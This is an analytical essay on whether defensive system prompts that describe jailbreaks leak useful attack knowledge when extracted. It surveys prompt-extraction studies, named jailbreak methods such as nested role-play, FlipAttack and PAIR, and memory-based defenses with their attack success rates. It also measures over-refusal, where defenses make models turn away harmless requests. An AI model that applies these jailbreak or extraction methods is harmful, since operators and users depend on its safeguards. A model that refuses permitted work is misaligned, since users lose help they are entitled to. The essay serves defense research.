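# Defensive Prompts and the Attack Knowledge They Can Leak

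## How could a defensive prompt help an attacker?

A defensive prompt is text that describes attacks to a language model so that the model can recognize and refuse them. Chatbot operators put this text in the hidden instructions that come before every conversation. In some newer systems, the software writes the text itself, adding a rule when an attack gets through. The method takes few resources and needs no access to the model's internals, but a determined user may be able to read the prompt's description of how people attack the system. Whether such a leak does real damage depends on several separate questions that are easily confused.

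### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A language model receives text and continues it. The operator, the company or person who deploys the model, sets the bot's task, tone and limits in a *system prompt*, which is placed before the conversation and which the user does not see. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, a few lines asking a support assistant to rely on the supplied documents, answer in steps and stay polite.

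A language model receives the system prompt, the user's question, fetched documents and saved notes from earlier sessions as one stream of tokens (the word fragments that models work in), and nothing in that stream reliably determines which text counts as instructions. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's guide to a list of security risks maintained by the nonprofit OWASP, contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can guard against hostile input by fixing the command in advance and passing in the user's text purely as data, a safeguard that language models lack. A model can recite its system prompt just as it can summarize an email the user has pasted in, because both are text in its input. Developers can train a model to keep its instructions private, but OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the entry on this subject in the list's previous edition, cautions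 that this training doesn't guarantee secrecy.

### Attacks and defenses

*Jailbreaks* are inputs designed to make a model do what its safety rules forbid. People write some of them by hand, often as a story or a role for the model to play. Programs find others by automated search, which can turn up strings no person would write. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper proposing a jailbreak defense, describes the range of jailbreaks as open-ended, fast-changing and hard to enumerate in advance. A jailbreak's form is separable from its subject, since the same fictional story can be used to request many forbidden things. An *attack pattern* is a description of the form alone.

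In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant reads for its user, such as a web page, and the assistant may then follow them as though the user had given them. OWASP also uses the term for hostile text that the user types, but the narrower sense is more useful when jailbreaks have their own name.

*Prompt extraction* means recovering a hidden prompt by interacting with the system. Xia and colleagues distinguish two standards of success: matching the original token by token, and producing a substitute that makes the model behave the same way. An attacker who wants attack patterns doesn't need to meet either standard, because a fair paraphrase of a list of tricks is about as useful as the original.

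A *defense memory* is a store of rules or cases drawn from past attacks. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes one that starts empty. After each exchange, the model acts as a judge and scores the answer for harmfulness from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as a successful attack. Unless the system had labeled the input benign, it then writes a rule containing a label for the method, a description of the form the attack took, and an instruction to refuse. The rule omits the harmful subject so that it covers a whole family of attacks. When the next input arrives, the system labels it, retrieves at most two relevant rules, and uses them to choose between a firm refusal, a softer refusal, and a normal answer.

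An *external classifier* is a separate model that recognizes attacks in place of the chatbot. It reads the input or output and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. The chatbot receives the verdict without the attack description the verdict is based on.

### The refund bot

Suppose an online shop runs a support bot that can issue refunds. After a quarter with heavy fraud, the shop adds a paragraph to the system prompt warning that some customers claim a parcel never arrived when the carrier has a signature for it, some send a photo of someone else's broken item, and some say another department has already approved the refund. The bot should decline these requests and pass them to a person. Fraudulent refunds fall, but a customer later somehow gets the bot to recite the paragraph.

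If the customer is merely curious, the leak does no harm. A customer who meant to cheat had probably already thought of claiming a parcel was missing, and learns only that the shop checks signatures. The lamp photograph might be a new idea. It will fail at this shop now, but it may well work at another shop whose bot has no such paragraph. The list also doesn't cover every trick, and a cheat who reads the three it names can reasonably guess that a different one will meet less suspicion.

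The shop has reasons not to worry much, though. Anyone who has worked in retail knows these tricks, and a cheat who sees that the bot is ready for them may give up. Real defensive prompts mostly guard against attacks on the model rather than abuse of a returns policy, but the same considerations apply.

### The worry as four premises

The case against putting attack descriptions in a prompt needs all of the following to hold:

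1. The defense contains attack knowledge.
2. An outsider can extract it.
3. The extracted text helps the attacker beyond what the attacker already knew or could easily find.
4. That harm outweighs the protection the text gives, compared with the alternatives.

Plenty of defensive text contains no attack knowledge. A line telling the bot to behave responsibly and refuse harmful requests gives an attacker nothing useful, so for a prompt like that the argument fails at premise 1. Hu and Hooi's rules, by contrast, exist to describe how attacks work, and each rule comes from an attack that succeeded at least once against the system that stores it. Hu and Hooi concede in their ethics statement that others could repurpose their analysis of attack patterns to get around safety mechanisms. They are referring to their research rather than to a leak from a running system, but the knowledge is of the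 same kind.

Premise 2 fails if the model that talks to outsiders never receives the text or won't reveal it. System design can keep the text from the model, but relying on the model to keep it secret seems unwise. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports successful extraction from all 41 commercial models tested, with success judged by how well repeated attempts agreed with one another. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a bot's restrictions by using it and watching how it responds. This weakens the worry as much as it supports it, because a leaked copy would then save the attacker some time and perhaps not much else.

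So premise 3 is about how much more an attacker can do with the text than without it. Much attack knowledge is public. Xia and colleagues point to JailbreakHub, a collection of more than 10,000 prompts from online communities, from which its makers selected 1,405 for use. Attackers learn very little from a defensive prompt that paraphrases the well-known prompts in such a collection.

The better case for premise 3 is that a defensive prompt can reveal what no public collection contains, namely which attacks this particular operator expects and when its bot makes exceptions. Zheng and colleagues argue that extraction therefore does harm beyond the loss of intellectual property, since an attacker who learns of an exception to a refusal rule can write a request that fits it. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, draws on research at the security company Akamai on more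 than 170 deployed assistants to claim that details of refusal mechanisms and workflow rules can turn a generic attack into a targeted one. Both claims are plausible, but they describe what an attacker could do and don't count attacks that succeeded because of a leak. Akamai also sells protection against this sort of probing. An experiment could settle the matter by measuring *adversarial utility*, the rise in attack success rate that comes from having the text. The experimenter would give the text to one group of attackers and withhold it from another, and premise 3 would be false if both groups did equally well.

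Premise 4 can fail even when the other three hold, and a little arithmetic shows how. Call the attack success rate $a_0$ with no defensive prompt, $a_1$ with the prompt when attackers have not read it, and $a_2$ with the prompt when they have. If a share $q$ of attackers hold the text, the overall rate is

$$(1-q)\,a_1 + q\,a_2$$

and the prompt is worth having, compared with nothing, as long as this stays below $a_0$. Take invented figures for the refund bot. Of every 100 attempts at an improper refund, 30 succeed with no warning paragraph, 10 succeed when the bot has the paragraph and the cheats have not seen it, and 18 succeed when they have. Adversarial utility is then 8 percentage points, which is real harm. Yet the shop is still better off with the paragraph even if every cheat in the country has a copy, because 18 is less than 30.

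Either of two changes to the figures would reverse that conclusion. If reading the paragraph raised cheats' successes to 40, above the rate with no defense at all, the shop would do better to delete it once more than two thirds of cheats had read it. Or if an external classifier would hold every cheat to 12 successes at the same cost, the original paragraph would be the worse choice as soon as a quarter of cheats had read it, even though it would still be better than no defense. Most of the disagreement over premise 4 will probably be about which alternative is realistic. The calculation also counts only attempts on this shop, so it leaves out the lamp photograph's use elsewhere. It holds the number of attempts fixed and ignores the honest customers whom an over-suspicious bot turns away.

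### Passwords, copied prompts and poisoned memories

Discussions of prompt leakage often mix this worry with three others that need different remedies.

The most familiar leaked secrets are passwords and access keys, which operators sometimes put in a system prompt or tool description. Anyone who extracts a key can use it at once. The operator can then revoke it and store the new one elsewhere, because the model never needed to read it. Attack knowledge doesn't give anyone access by itself, but nobody can revoke it after a leak.

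Theft of the prompt as a product is a separate problem from leaking attack knowledge. Xia and colleagues describe system prompts as intellectual property and note that good ones have commercial value. Someone who steals a prompt for that value wants to run it, or something equivalent, and the owner loses out as soon as a competitor has a working copy, even if nobody attacks anything. A paragraph about refund fraud might have no commercial value and still help someone commit that fraud.

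In a poisoning attack, the attacker writes to a memory instead of reading from it. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark of persistent attacks on the memories of AI agents, includes tests that trigger the planted attack only after 100 harmless sessions. OWASP gives "Memory & Context Poisoning" its own entry in a separate list for agents. A defense memory is plausibly vulnerable to both leaks and poisoning, because it makes its rules from attacks that outsiders supply. But checking what goes into the memory does not prevent leaks.

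### OWASP's advice

In its 2025 entry, OWASP tells operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It argues that disclosure only exposes an underlying fault, such as a stored password or a permission check left to the model, and that the fault is what needs fixing. For the refund bot, this means the payment system should check the carrier's record itself before any money moves, regardless of what the bot has accepted as true.

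The entry plays down disclosure itself, but it lists revealing filtering criteria among its common examples of risk. In one of its scenarios, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids certain outputs, then uses prompt injection to bypass those prohibitions and run code on the operator's machine. The scenario is hypothetical, and the entry doesn't state whether the attacker would have failed without the extracted text.

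The newer edition, OWASP (2026), is dated 3 August 2026. The entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and covers tool descriptions and retrieved policy text as well as the system prompt. It has dropped from seventh place to eighth, but HackerDNA reports that a community vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for only a quarter, so the position reflects opinion more than counted harm. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, summarizes the new advice, which is to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, keep credentials out of it, and avoid making it the sole control for authorization or policy enforcement. "Sole" is milder than the 2025 wording and seems to allow a defensive prompt as one layer among several. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training vendor's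 account of the same entry, treats exposure as a security matter when the contents materially increase what an attacker can do, which is close to premise 3. It lists evading refusal rules as one possible result.

In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, the list's founder, advises security teams to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do. Such controls work well for refunds, where a payment system can check a fact, but less well when the answer's text is itself the harm, because there may be no later step to guard.

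OWASP's usual remedy for sensitive material, moving it to a system the model does not access, also suits attack descriptions less well than passwords. A chatbot can work without seeing a password, but it cannot use a description of an attack that it never reads, so an operator who moves the description out of the prompt must also move the job of recognizing attacks. The 2025 entry does recommend using systems outside the model to detect harmful content. HackerDNA objects that attackers can manipulate a second model just as they can the first. That is true, but an attacker who gets past a classifier does not necessarily learn what it checks for.

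## What attack knowledge do these defenses contain, and how well do they protect?

An operator has reason to put attack knowledge in a defensive prompt, where it could leak, only if it protects better than vaguer text would. The vaguest defenses are a sentence or two asking the model to be responsible. Others show the model examples of refused attacks, name the tricks to watch for, or store rules that the system wrote after an attack got through. More specific text mostly protects better, but the largest gains come from systems that fetch a little of it at a time and use it to make a separate decision, rather than pasting a long list of attacks into a prompt.

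### Reminders to be responsible

The simplest defense, usually called a self-reminder, is text that tells the model to answer responsibly. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) gave it that name in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. Hu and Hooi use a similar defense as a baseline, a short system prompt that tells the model it is a safety-aware assistant and must refuse harmful, illegal or unethical requests.

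This prompt leaks nothing useful to an attacker, but it also gave very little protection. Hu and Hooi applied four published jailbreak methods to a standard set of 520 harmful requests and had a separate model score the answers for harm. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the four methods succeeded 32% of the time on average with no defense and 30% with the prompt.

Reminders did better in some other tests. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tried one on three small open models. The average success rate of an attack that appends a machine-written suffix fell from 35% to 11%, and that of ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as a routine task, fell from 58% to 30%. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, found that a reminder on Qwen3-8B cut the success rate of PAIR, in which an attacking model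 keeps rewording the request, from 92% to 39%. The reminder did not reduce ReNeLLM's success rate, which was 77% without it and 82% with it.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the studies count different things. Chen and colleagues count harmful answers, whereas Choi and colleagues count every harmful prompt that gets past the defense, even if the answer is confused or useless. These counts can differ widely. In Hu and Hooi's tests, undefended Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of the prompts from FlipAttack, which scrambles the request's text, but gave a harmful answer to only 30% of them. Attack success rates are therefore useful for comparing defenses within one of these studies, but close to meaningless for comparing results across them.

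Vague text has a drawback too, because it can make a model refuse harmless requests. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B refused between 16% and 20% of harmless requests with the reminder and less than 2% without it. A model told only in general terms to be careful may have no good way to tell which odd-looking requests call for caution.

### Examples of refused attacks

In-context defense, a method from 2023, places a fixed set of demonstrations in the prompt, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. If the requests are plain, the demonstrations reveal no attack pattern, since it is well known that people ask chatbots how to build weapons.

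Fixed demonstrations transfer badly to unfamiliar attacks. Chen and colleagues tested them against Skeleton Key, an attack that Microsoft disclosed in 2024. The attack succeeded 53% of the time on average with no defense and about 41% with the demonstrations. With demonstrations built from ReNeLLM prompts instead, the rate was 43%. Demonstrations of the wrong attack therefore protected no better than demonstrations containing no attack knowledge, which is a fairly strong argument for giving the model specific text about the attack it is facing.

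Safety Context Retrieval starts with a pool of 50,000 plain harmful requests from a public dataset, each paired with a refusal. When developers identify a new attack, they apply it to a batch of harmful requests, generate a refusal for each resulting prompt, and add the pairs to the pool. For each user message, the system finds the most similar stored prompts using an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. It places up to four of these prompts, with their refusals, in the instructions of the model that answers.

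When Chen and colleagues added 100 examples of each new attack to the pool, Skeleton Key's average success rate fell to 20% and ReNeLLM's to 10%. Retrieval probably needed far fewer examples, since the system found the right kind almost every time once the pool held 8 to 16 examples of either attack.

The pool also helped against older attacks, though it apparently contained only plain requests. The suffix attack's success rate fell from 35% to 2.5%, compared with 10% with the fixed demonstrations, and PAIR's fell from 33% to 16%. Plain requests contain no information about how to attack a model, so this is some evidence that choosing text to match the user's subject can provide much of the protection that attack knowledge is supposed to provide.

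Each attack-specific entry is a complete attack prompt, including its harmful subject, so a leaked entry gives an attacker more than a rule describing the same attack would. Worked examples therefore reveal the least of any specific text when they contain plain requests, and the most when they contain attack prompts. The stored attacks in the experiments all came from published research, so a leak would have taught a well-read attacker nothing new. An operator who stored attacks from its own traffic couldn't assume that.

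Retrieval increased total running time on one standard test from 49 to 81 seconds, and the embedding model needed 29 GB of graphics memory. Average scores on coding, arithmetic and general knowledge barely changed. But those questions look nothing like attacks, so the scores don't measure how often the system would refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks.

### Named patterns, and what developers publish

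An operator can also name attack patterns in the prompt without giving examples, as in the "attack-aware" prompt from Zheng and colleagues' extraction study. For deployed products, the best evidence is the text that developers publish themselves, which contains surprisingly little about jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, organizes its refusal rules by subject: child safety, weapons, drugs, malicious code, copyrighted works. It also names a few pretexts. Claude should decline technical details about weapons however the user frames the request, and should not assume that the user has a legitimate research purpose. It should decline to write malware even when the user says it is for education. The passage on song lyrics is the most specific. It covers users who paste in a song line by line and call it their own, and users who return with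 a narrower version of a request Claude has already declined.

These attack patterns are simple enough that anyone might think of them in a minute. The refusal rules contain nothing about encodings, nested stories or machine-written suffixes, which are the methods that the research systems mostly defend against.

Anthropic's prompt tells Claude that when it declines for reasons of child safety, it should state the principle but not reveal which cues it noticed or where the line is, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". This is the concern about leaks in premise 3. Anthropic publishes the prompt anyway, which is less odd than it sounds because the published rules mostly stay at the level of principle. The prompt also names six reminders that Anthropic may send to Claude when a classifier fires or some other condition is met, including one about cybersecurity and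 one about ethics. It doesn't list what triggers them or repeat any detailed attack knowledge the classifiers may have.

Another prompt that Anthropic publishes includes an even more general rule, under which Claude should help by default and decline only when helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm.

General text of this kind may help a strong model more than Hu and Hooi's baseline helped small ones. In the system card for Opus 5 (the safety report issued with the model), Anthropic states that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with using it through the programming interface with no system prompt. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports some worse responses about suicide and self-harm and room for improvement on child safety, and says updates to the prompt largely fixed both. These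 results cover harmful and sensitive requests in general and don't isolate jailbreaks, against which a bare instruction is probably weakest.

Published prompts are also incomplete. According to *System prompts*, the index page for these documents, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions used in other chats. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) welcomes the publication but regrets that it does not cover the coding product Claude Code or the office-work product Claude Cowork.

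xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, takes a similar line. Willison quotes the company as saying that it deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks of Grok. The published lines that Willison reproduces tell Grok to rely on its own analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity, and have no bearing on jailbreaks. But the published copies can lag behind the real ones. In July 2025 Willison looked for a prompt line that Grok's account of its antisemitic posts had blamed, and did not find it in the published history. So the official texts set a lower bound on how much attack knowledge deployed prompts contain. That bound is low, and premise 1 looks weak for the prompts that are easiest to inspect.

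### Rules written after a failure

Research systems are where detailed attack knowledge accumulates. Hu and Hooi's rule memory handles each message in six steps:

1. **Label the input.** A model call classifies the form of the message. It returns "benign", a label already in the memory, or "other" if the message looks like an attack that no existing label fits.
2. **Fetch rules.** The system takes at most two rules with the same label. If there are none, a model picks the most similar rules, and a keyword match serves as the last resort.
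3. **Set a policy.** A second call decides how firmly to refuse, if at all. Where rules conflict, the stricter policy wins.
4. **Answer.** The system writes the policy into the instructions of the answering model. For a firm refusal these include the label and the rule, along with an order to refuse briefly and not repeat the request.
5. **Judge the answer.** The model scores what it has just produced for harm.
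6. **Write a rule.** If the answer was harmful and the input's label was not "benign", another call writes a rule. The system discards near-duplicates and keeps at most four rules per label.

Each rule describes an attack and says how to respond in one sentence, "if the request uses $P$, then $D$". In one published example, $P$ is role-play nested inside role-play to draw out harmful instructions, and $D$ is to refuse and give no steps. The prompt used to generate the rules forbids quoting the user or including code, commands or other operational detail, so a leaked rule is much less useful to an attacker than a leaked prompt from Safety Context Retrieval. From the example above, an attacker would learn that nested role-play once worked on this system, but researchers had already published that method in 2023. A rule based on an unpublished method would be more useful to an attacker.

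An attack that passes for benign in step 1 triggers no rules, and if it succeeds, the system doesn't learn from it in step 6. The memory can therefore improve only against attacks that already look suspicious.

The results are nonetheless strong. The figures below show the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer, averaged over the four attack methods. AutoDefense is an earlier system that uses several agents to check each answer and stores nothing between requests.

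| Model | No defense | Defense prompt | AutoDefense | Rule memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 30% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 32% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17% | 16% | 5% | 0.3% |

These figures include the early attacks that succeeded while the memory was still empty. On Gemini, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch of 20 attacks.

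However, the test is easier for the memory than real traffic would be. Hu and Hooi sent each attack method as its own stream, starting from an empty memory, so the system met hundreds of attacks of one kind in a row and needed to learn only one lesson. The result shows that a rule generalizes from one harmful subject to another within the same method, but it is weaker evidence that the defense would stop an attack that arrives once among thousands of ordinary messages. The abstract also reports that the defense withstands an attack that combines methods to avoid triggering the rules, but the paper gives no figures for this.

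The appendix includes a comparison with AegisLLM, another multi-agent system, which keeps no knowledge from one request to the next. On Qwen2.5-7B it let through 1% to 4% of attacks across the four methods, about as good as the rule memory. Hu and Hooi acknowledge it as a strong peer on single requests but argue that having to work everything out afresh each time is a disadvantage. Keeping no knowledge between requests might be an advantage for an operator worried about leaks. AegisLLM did worse on outright refusals, failing to refuse 61% of FlipAttack prompts, although only 1% of the answers were harmful.

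The memory uses 3.07 times as many model calls as an undefended model and takes 1.43 times as long. Hu and Hooi attribute this to three calls per message, one each for labeling, policy and answering. Their algorithm also has a model judge every answer, which the count seems to leave out, so a faithful implementation may make closer to four calls per message.

It also made the system refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a collection of safe questions that contain alarming words, Qwen2.5-7B refused 3.6% with an empty memory and 9.6% after the memory had absorbed all four attack methods. Hu and Hooi blame the labeling step for mistaking phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks, and claim in their abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows. That seems too generous to the defense. When the memory is empty, a wrong label does no damage because it has no rule to trigger,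 so the rules are part of the cause even if the labeling is what needs fixing.

### Fetching two rules beat listing them all

Hu and Hooi's ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to measure its contribution, produced the most useful result for anyone writing a defensive prompt. When they skipped the matching step and gave the model every accumulated rule on every message, attack success rose substantially. The model had no clear indication of which rule applied, and it often failed to refuse.

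The full list may work less well than fetched rules because, along with the relevant rule, it includes a lot of text about other attacks, and small models in particular are easily distracted. In another test, which fits this explanation, fetching one rule worked essentially as well as fetching two, and allowing more rules mainly made the prompt longer.

A second version, which kept the matching but removed the policy step, also did much worse. Without that step, the model received the relevant rules as reminders and had to decide what to do. The rule text therefore seems to help mainly because the policy step turns it into a definite order to refuse. None of the ablations tests whether the order would work as well without the accompanying label and rule. It plausibly would, in which case the answering model would not need the attack description.

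Both results come from testing one attack method, CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code, on two small models. A stronger model might cope with a long list. But a static prompt that names every known trick makes attack knowledge easiest to leak all at once, and on this evidence it is also a poor way to use that knowledge. The arrangement that protected best gave the model at most two rules per message.

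### MEMBRANE's two-sided cells

A rule that only describes attacks tends to catch harmless requests that look like them. To address this, Choi and colleagues built MEMBRANE, a guard model that reads each request before the chatbot does and either blocks it or passes it on. The guard consults a memory made of *cells*, each of which pairs the conditions for blocking a request with the conditions for allowing a similar one. A cell about persuasion might block requests that use fiction or research as a pretext for getting operational details about weapons, but allow requests to brainstorm safety measures that use the same vocabulary.

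The system files each cell under one of eight broad families of attack, with a ninth category for everything else. The cell also records the kind of action requested, the harm intended, and the evidence the guard should look for. When the guard protects an agent (a chatbot that can use tools), the cell also describes the relevant tool action and when it is safe.

The system builds cells from pairs of requests that look alike, one harmful and one harmless. After the guard has judged both, a planning step decides whether to create, revise or delete a cell, or do nothing. A writing step fills in the content, and ordinary code rejects duplicates and malformed entries. The memory holds at most 200 cells. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves up to 15 cells by similarity, a model call discards those that don't apply, and a second call judges the request using the rest.

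A cell is more informative than one of Hu and Hooi's rules because it describes both what the guard will allow and what it will block. The guard's instructions are to allow a request that clearly matches a cell's safe condition, even when other features look suspicious. Choi and colleagues do not test an attacker who has the guard's prompt and writes requests to match a safe condition.

The MEMBRANE evaluation used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and 320 harmless counterparts. Six published attack methods disguised the harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B served as both chatbot and guard. Among the attacks, PAP relies on persuasion, TAP searches through many rewordings, and AutoDAN-Turbo draws on a library of strategies that worked before. LlamaGuard3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner in the table are classifiers trained in advance to recognize harmful content. The last column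 gives the range of false refusal rates, and the others give attack success rates, all in percent.

| Defense | PAIR | PAP | TAP | ReNeLLM | FlipAttack | AutoDAN-Turbo | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 87.2 | 93.8 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 0.9–1.6 |
| Self-reminder | 39.4 | 35.9 | 42.5 | 82.2 | 85.9 | 52.5 | 15.9–20.0 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 41.6 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 28.8 | 45.0 | 67.2 | 3.4 |
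| WildGuard | 28.4 | 32.8 | 25.0 | 50.3 | 35.3 | 31.6 | 11.9–12.2 |
| GuardReasoner | 21.3 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 60.6 | 7.8 | 19.1 | 6.9–7.2 |
| MEMBRANE | 16.0 | 22.3 | 8.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 2.9–6.1 |

Five of the six attack methods succeed least often against MEMBRANE, while GuardReasoner does slightly better against the sixth, AutoDAN-Turbo. The comparison somewhat favors MEMBRANE because it had already learned from examples of these methods applied to other requests, and the trained classifiers had not.

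Choi and colleagues tested how much the protection depends on knowledge of the particular attack by withholding one method at a time. With a smaller, frozen memory built from the other five methods, 47% of PAP attacks and 15% of FlipAttack attacks got through. When the memory could keep learning from the new attack as it arrived, those rates fell to 27% and 0.7%. Much of the protection therefore comes from knowledge of the particular attack, although cells learned from other methods also provide a fair amount.

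Classifiers trained on the same interactions store the knowledge in a model's weights, where there is no text to recite. On attacks new to both systems, a trained version of Qwen3-8B let through only about 1% but refused between 17.5% and 20.4% of harmless requests. MEMBRANE, which kept learning during the test, let through about 13% of attacks and refused 3.6% to 5.4% of harmless requests. An operator would pick the trained classifier if even one harmful answer would be worse than losing customers over mistaken refusals, and MEMBRANE's memory otherwise.

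### How much of the gain comes from attack descriptions?

Choi and colleagues rebuilt the system one part at a time and measured the average over the six attacks and the undisguised requests. This is probably the cleanest available evidence on what attack descriptions contribute, because the guard model stays the same while its input text changes.

| What the guard has | Attack success | False refusals |
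|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Past requests with the guard's verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Structured descriptions of attacks instead | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| The same, with criteria for blocking and allowing | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| The same, learned from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% |
| The same, with irrelevant cells filtered out | 11.2% | 3.9% |

Most of the drop in attack success comes from describing the attacks to the guard. Showing it raw past cases helps far less. The descriptions also make the guard refuse seven times as many harmless requests, but adding the harmless half of each pair removes most of those refusals without reducing protection. If the same holds for ordinary defensive prompts, operators who list attack patterns without saying what to allow are causing more refusals of harmless requests than the protection requires.

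Most of the improvement arrives early. Choi and colleagues measure it with a combined score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-\mathrm{ASR})(1-\mathrm{FRR})}{(1-\mathrm{ASR})+(1-\mathrm{FRR})}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and FRR the false refusal rate. A guard that blocks everything scores zero, and so does one that blocks nothing. The first seven cells raised the score by 20 points, out of an eventual gain of 32.6 from a warm-up on 80 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. Later examples mostly refined existing cells. An operator can therefore get much of the protection from very little text, which is good for cost. But if most of the value lies in a handful of cells, an attacker doesn't need to extract the whole memory to learn most of what it contains.

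### The attacks that still get through

MEMBRANE does much worse with agents. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for tool-using models, it admitted 53% of the tasks disguised by PAP, 44% of those disguised by PAIR and 43% of those disguised by AutoDAN-Turbo. An unguarded agent admitted at least 96% of these disguised tasks. The three attacks produce fluent, reasonable-sounding requests, so a cell has no odd form to describe. TrustAgent, which gives the agent a written safety constitution, admitted no more than 15% under any of the six attacks, but it also refused 73% to 85% of harmless tasks, which makes it impractical for a product.

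Letting the memory learn during use also helped here. In the withheld-attack test, admitted PAP tasks fell from 74% to 35%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5% to 17%. An admitted task doesn't necessarily succeed. The agents didn't execute anything, so the benchmark's grader scored how fully the model described carrying out each harmful task. Under PAP, the average score was 31 out of 100 with no guard and 19.5 with MEMBRANE.

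The false refusal rates on HarmBench probably understate how often every system refuses harmless requests, because the harmless counterparts were easy to recognize as harmless. Three of the paper's authors rated how harmful a sample of them looked, and the average was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous, MEMBRANE refused 33.5%. The same guard refused 56.9% without the memory, so the memory helped, but LlamaGuard3 refused only 18.7%.

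Speed may matter more to some operators than any of this. Choi and colleagues found that MEMBRANE took an average of 12.9 seconds per request on their hardware, compared with 1.3 seconds for a self-reminder. Turning off MEMBRANE's filtering step cuts this to 2.3 seconds and lowers its combined score on HarmBench by less than two points.

### Mostly small, open models

Both 2026 systems were tested mostly on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the models behind major chatbots. Hu and Hooi also tested one commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and the rule memory worked at least as well on it as on the small models. Choi and colleagues tested two commercial models, but only without MEMBRANE, because it needs technical outputs that those providers don't expose.

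Results without the guard suggest that a better model can make some of this defensive text unnecessary. With no added defense, GPT-5-Mini let through between 0.6% and 11.2% of HarmBench attacks, depending on the method. Its rate was lower than that of Qwen3-8B with MEMBRANE on four of the six methods. On the agent tasks, GPT-5-Mini still let through between 48% and 65% of attacks, so a defense could help more there.

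MEMBRANE's results also vary considerably between open models. With Qwen3-32B, attack success on HarmBench was at most 13.4%, but refusals of harmless agent tasks rose to 35–48%, from 7–14% with the 8-billion-parameter version. With Qwen3-4B, MEMBRANE did not help against AutoDAN-Turbo, which succeeded 85% of the time with the guard and 80% without it. A guard must be able to apply a written description to a disguised request, and a model with that ability may already resist many of the attacks described. It is therefore unclear how much an attack memory would add to the strongest models of late 2026.

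## How easily can a hidden prompt be extracted?

An outsider can usually get the gist of a hidden prompt by asking the model that reads it, often with a single request. Outsiders rarely recover the exact wording, and the best-known success figure includes models that may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. A paraphrased attack pattern is about as useful as the original, so premise 2 probably holds for any text that a public chatbot reads. However, the main studies don't measure how much of a list of attack patterns an outsider can extract, which is the figure an operator would most want.

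### Early attacks

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) was one of the earliest studies of prompt extraction. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) group its attacks with a first generation that relied on fixed requests. They say these attacks worked on the simple models of the time, but safety training now easily weakens them.

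PLeak, from 2024, used an automated search to write requests, tuning them on a stand-in model before trying them on the real target. That same year, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a model to infer a prompt from the answers it produces. Raccoon, also from 2024, is a benchmark with its own catalog of handwritten requests. Newer studies use these methods as baselines, and the oldest style of attack still works better than Li and colleagues suggest.

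### Measuring how close a copy is

Extraction studies report how similar the recovered text is to the true prompt, and the result depends heavily on how they measure it.

The oldest measures, including BLEU and ROUGE-L, count shared words and phrases. These two were designed to judge translations and summaries, and Li and colleagues show how badly they can mislead. In their example, the true prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarize them. A copy that tells the agent to refuse all three tasks scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L because it reuses nearly all the words, while a copy that gives the right instructions in different words scores 27.

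Most recent work compares meaning instead, using the vectors that an embedding model produces. The similarity of texts $A$ and $B$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_A\cdot\mathbf{e}_B}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_A\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_B\rVert}$$

Identical texts score 1, but two texts about the same general subject can score 0.7 without sharing any specific details, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the prompt leaked. When Li and colleagues attacked MobileAgent, a program that operates a phone for its user, one older method scored 0.74 on this measure but recovered none of the prompt's important terms.

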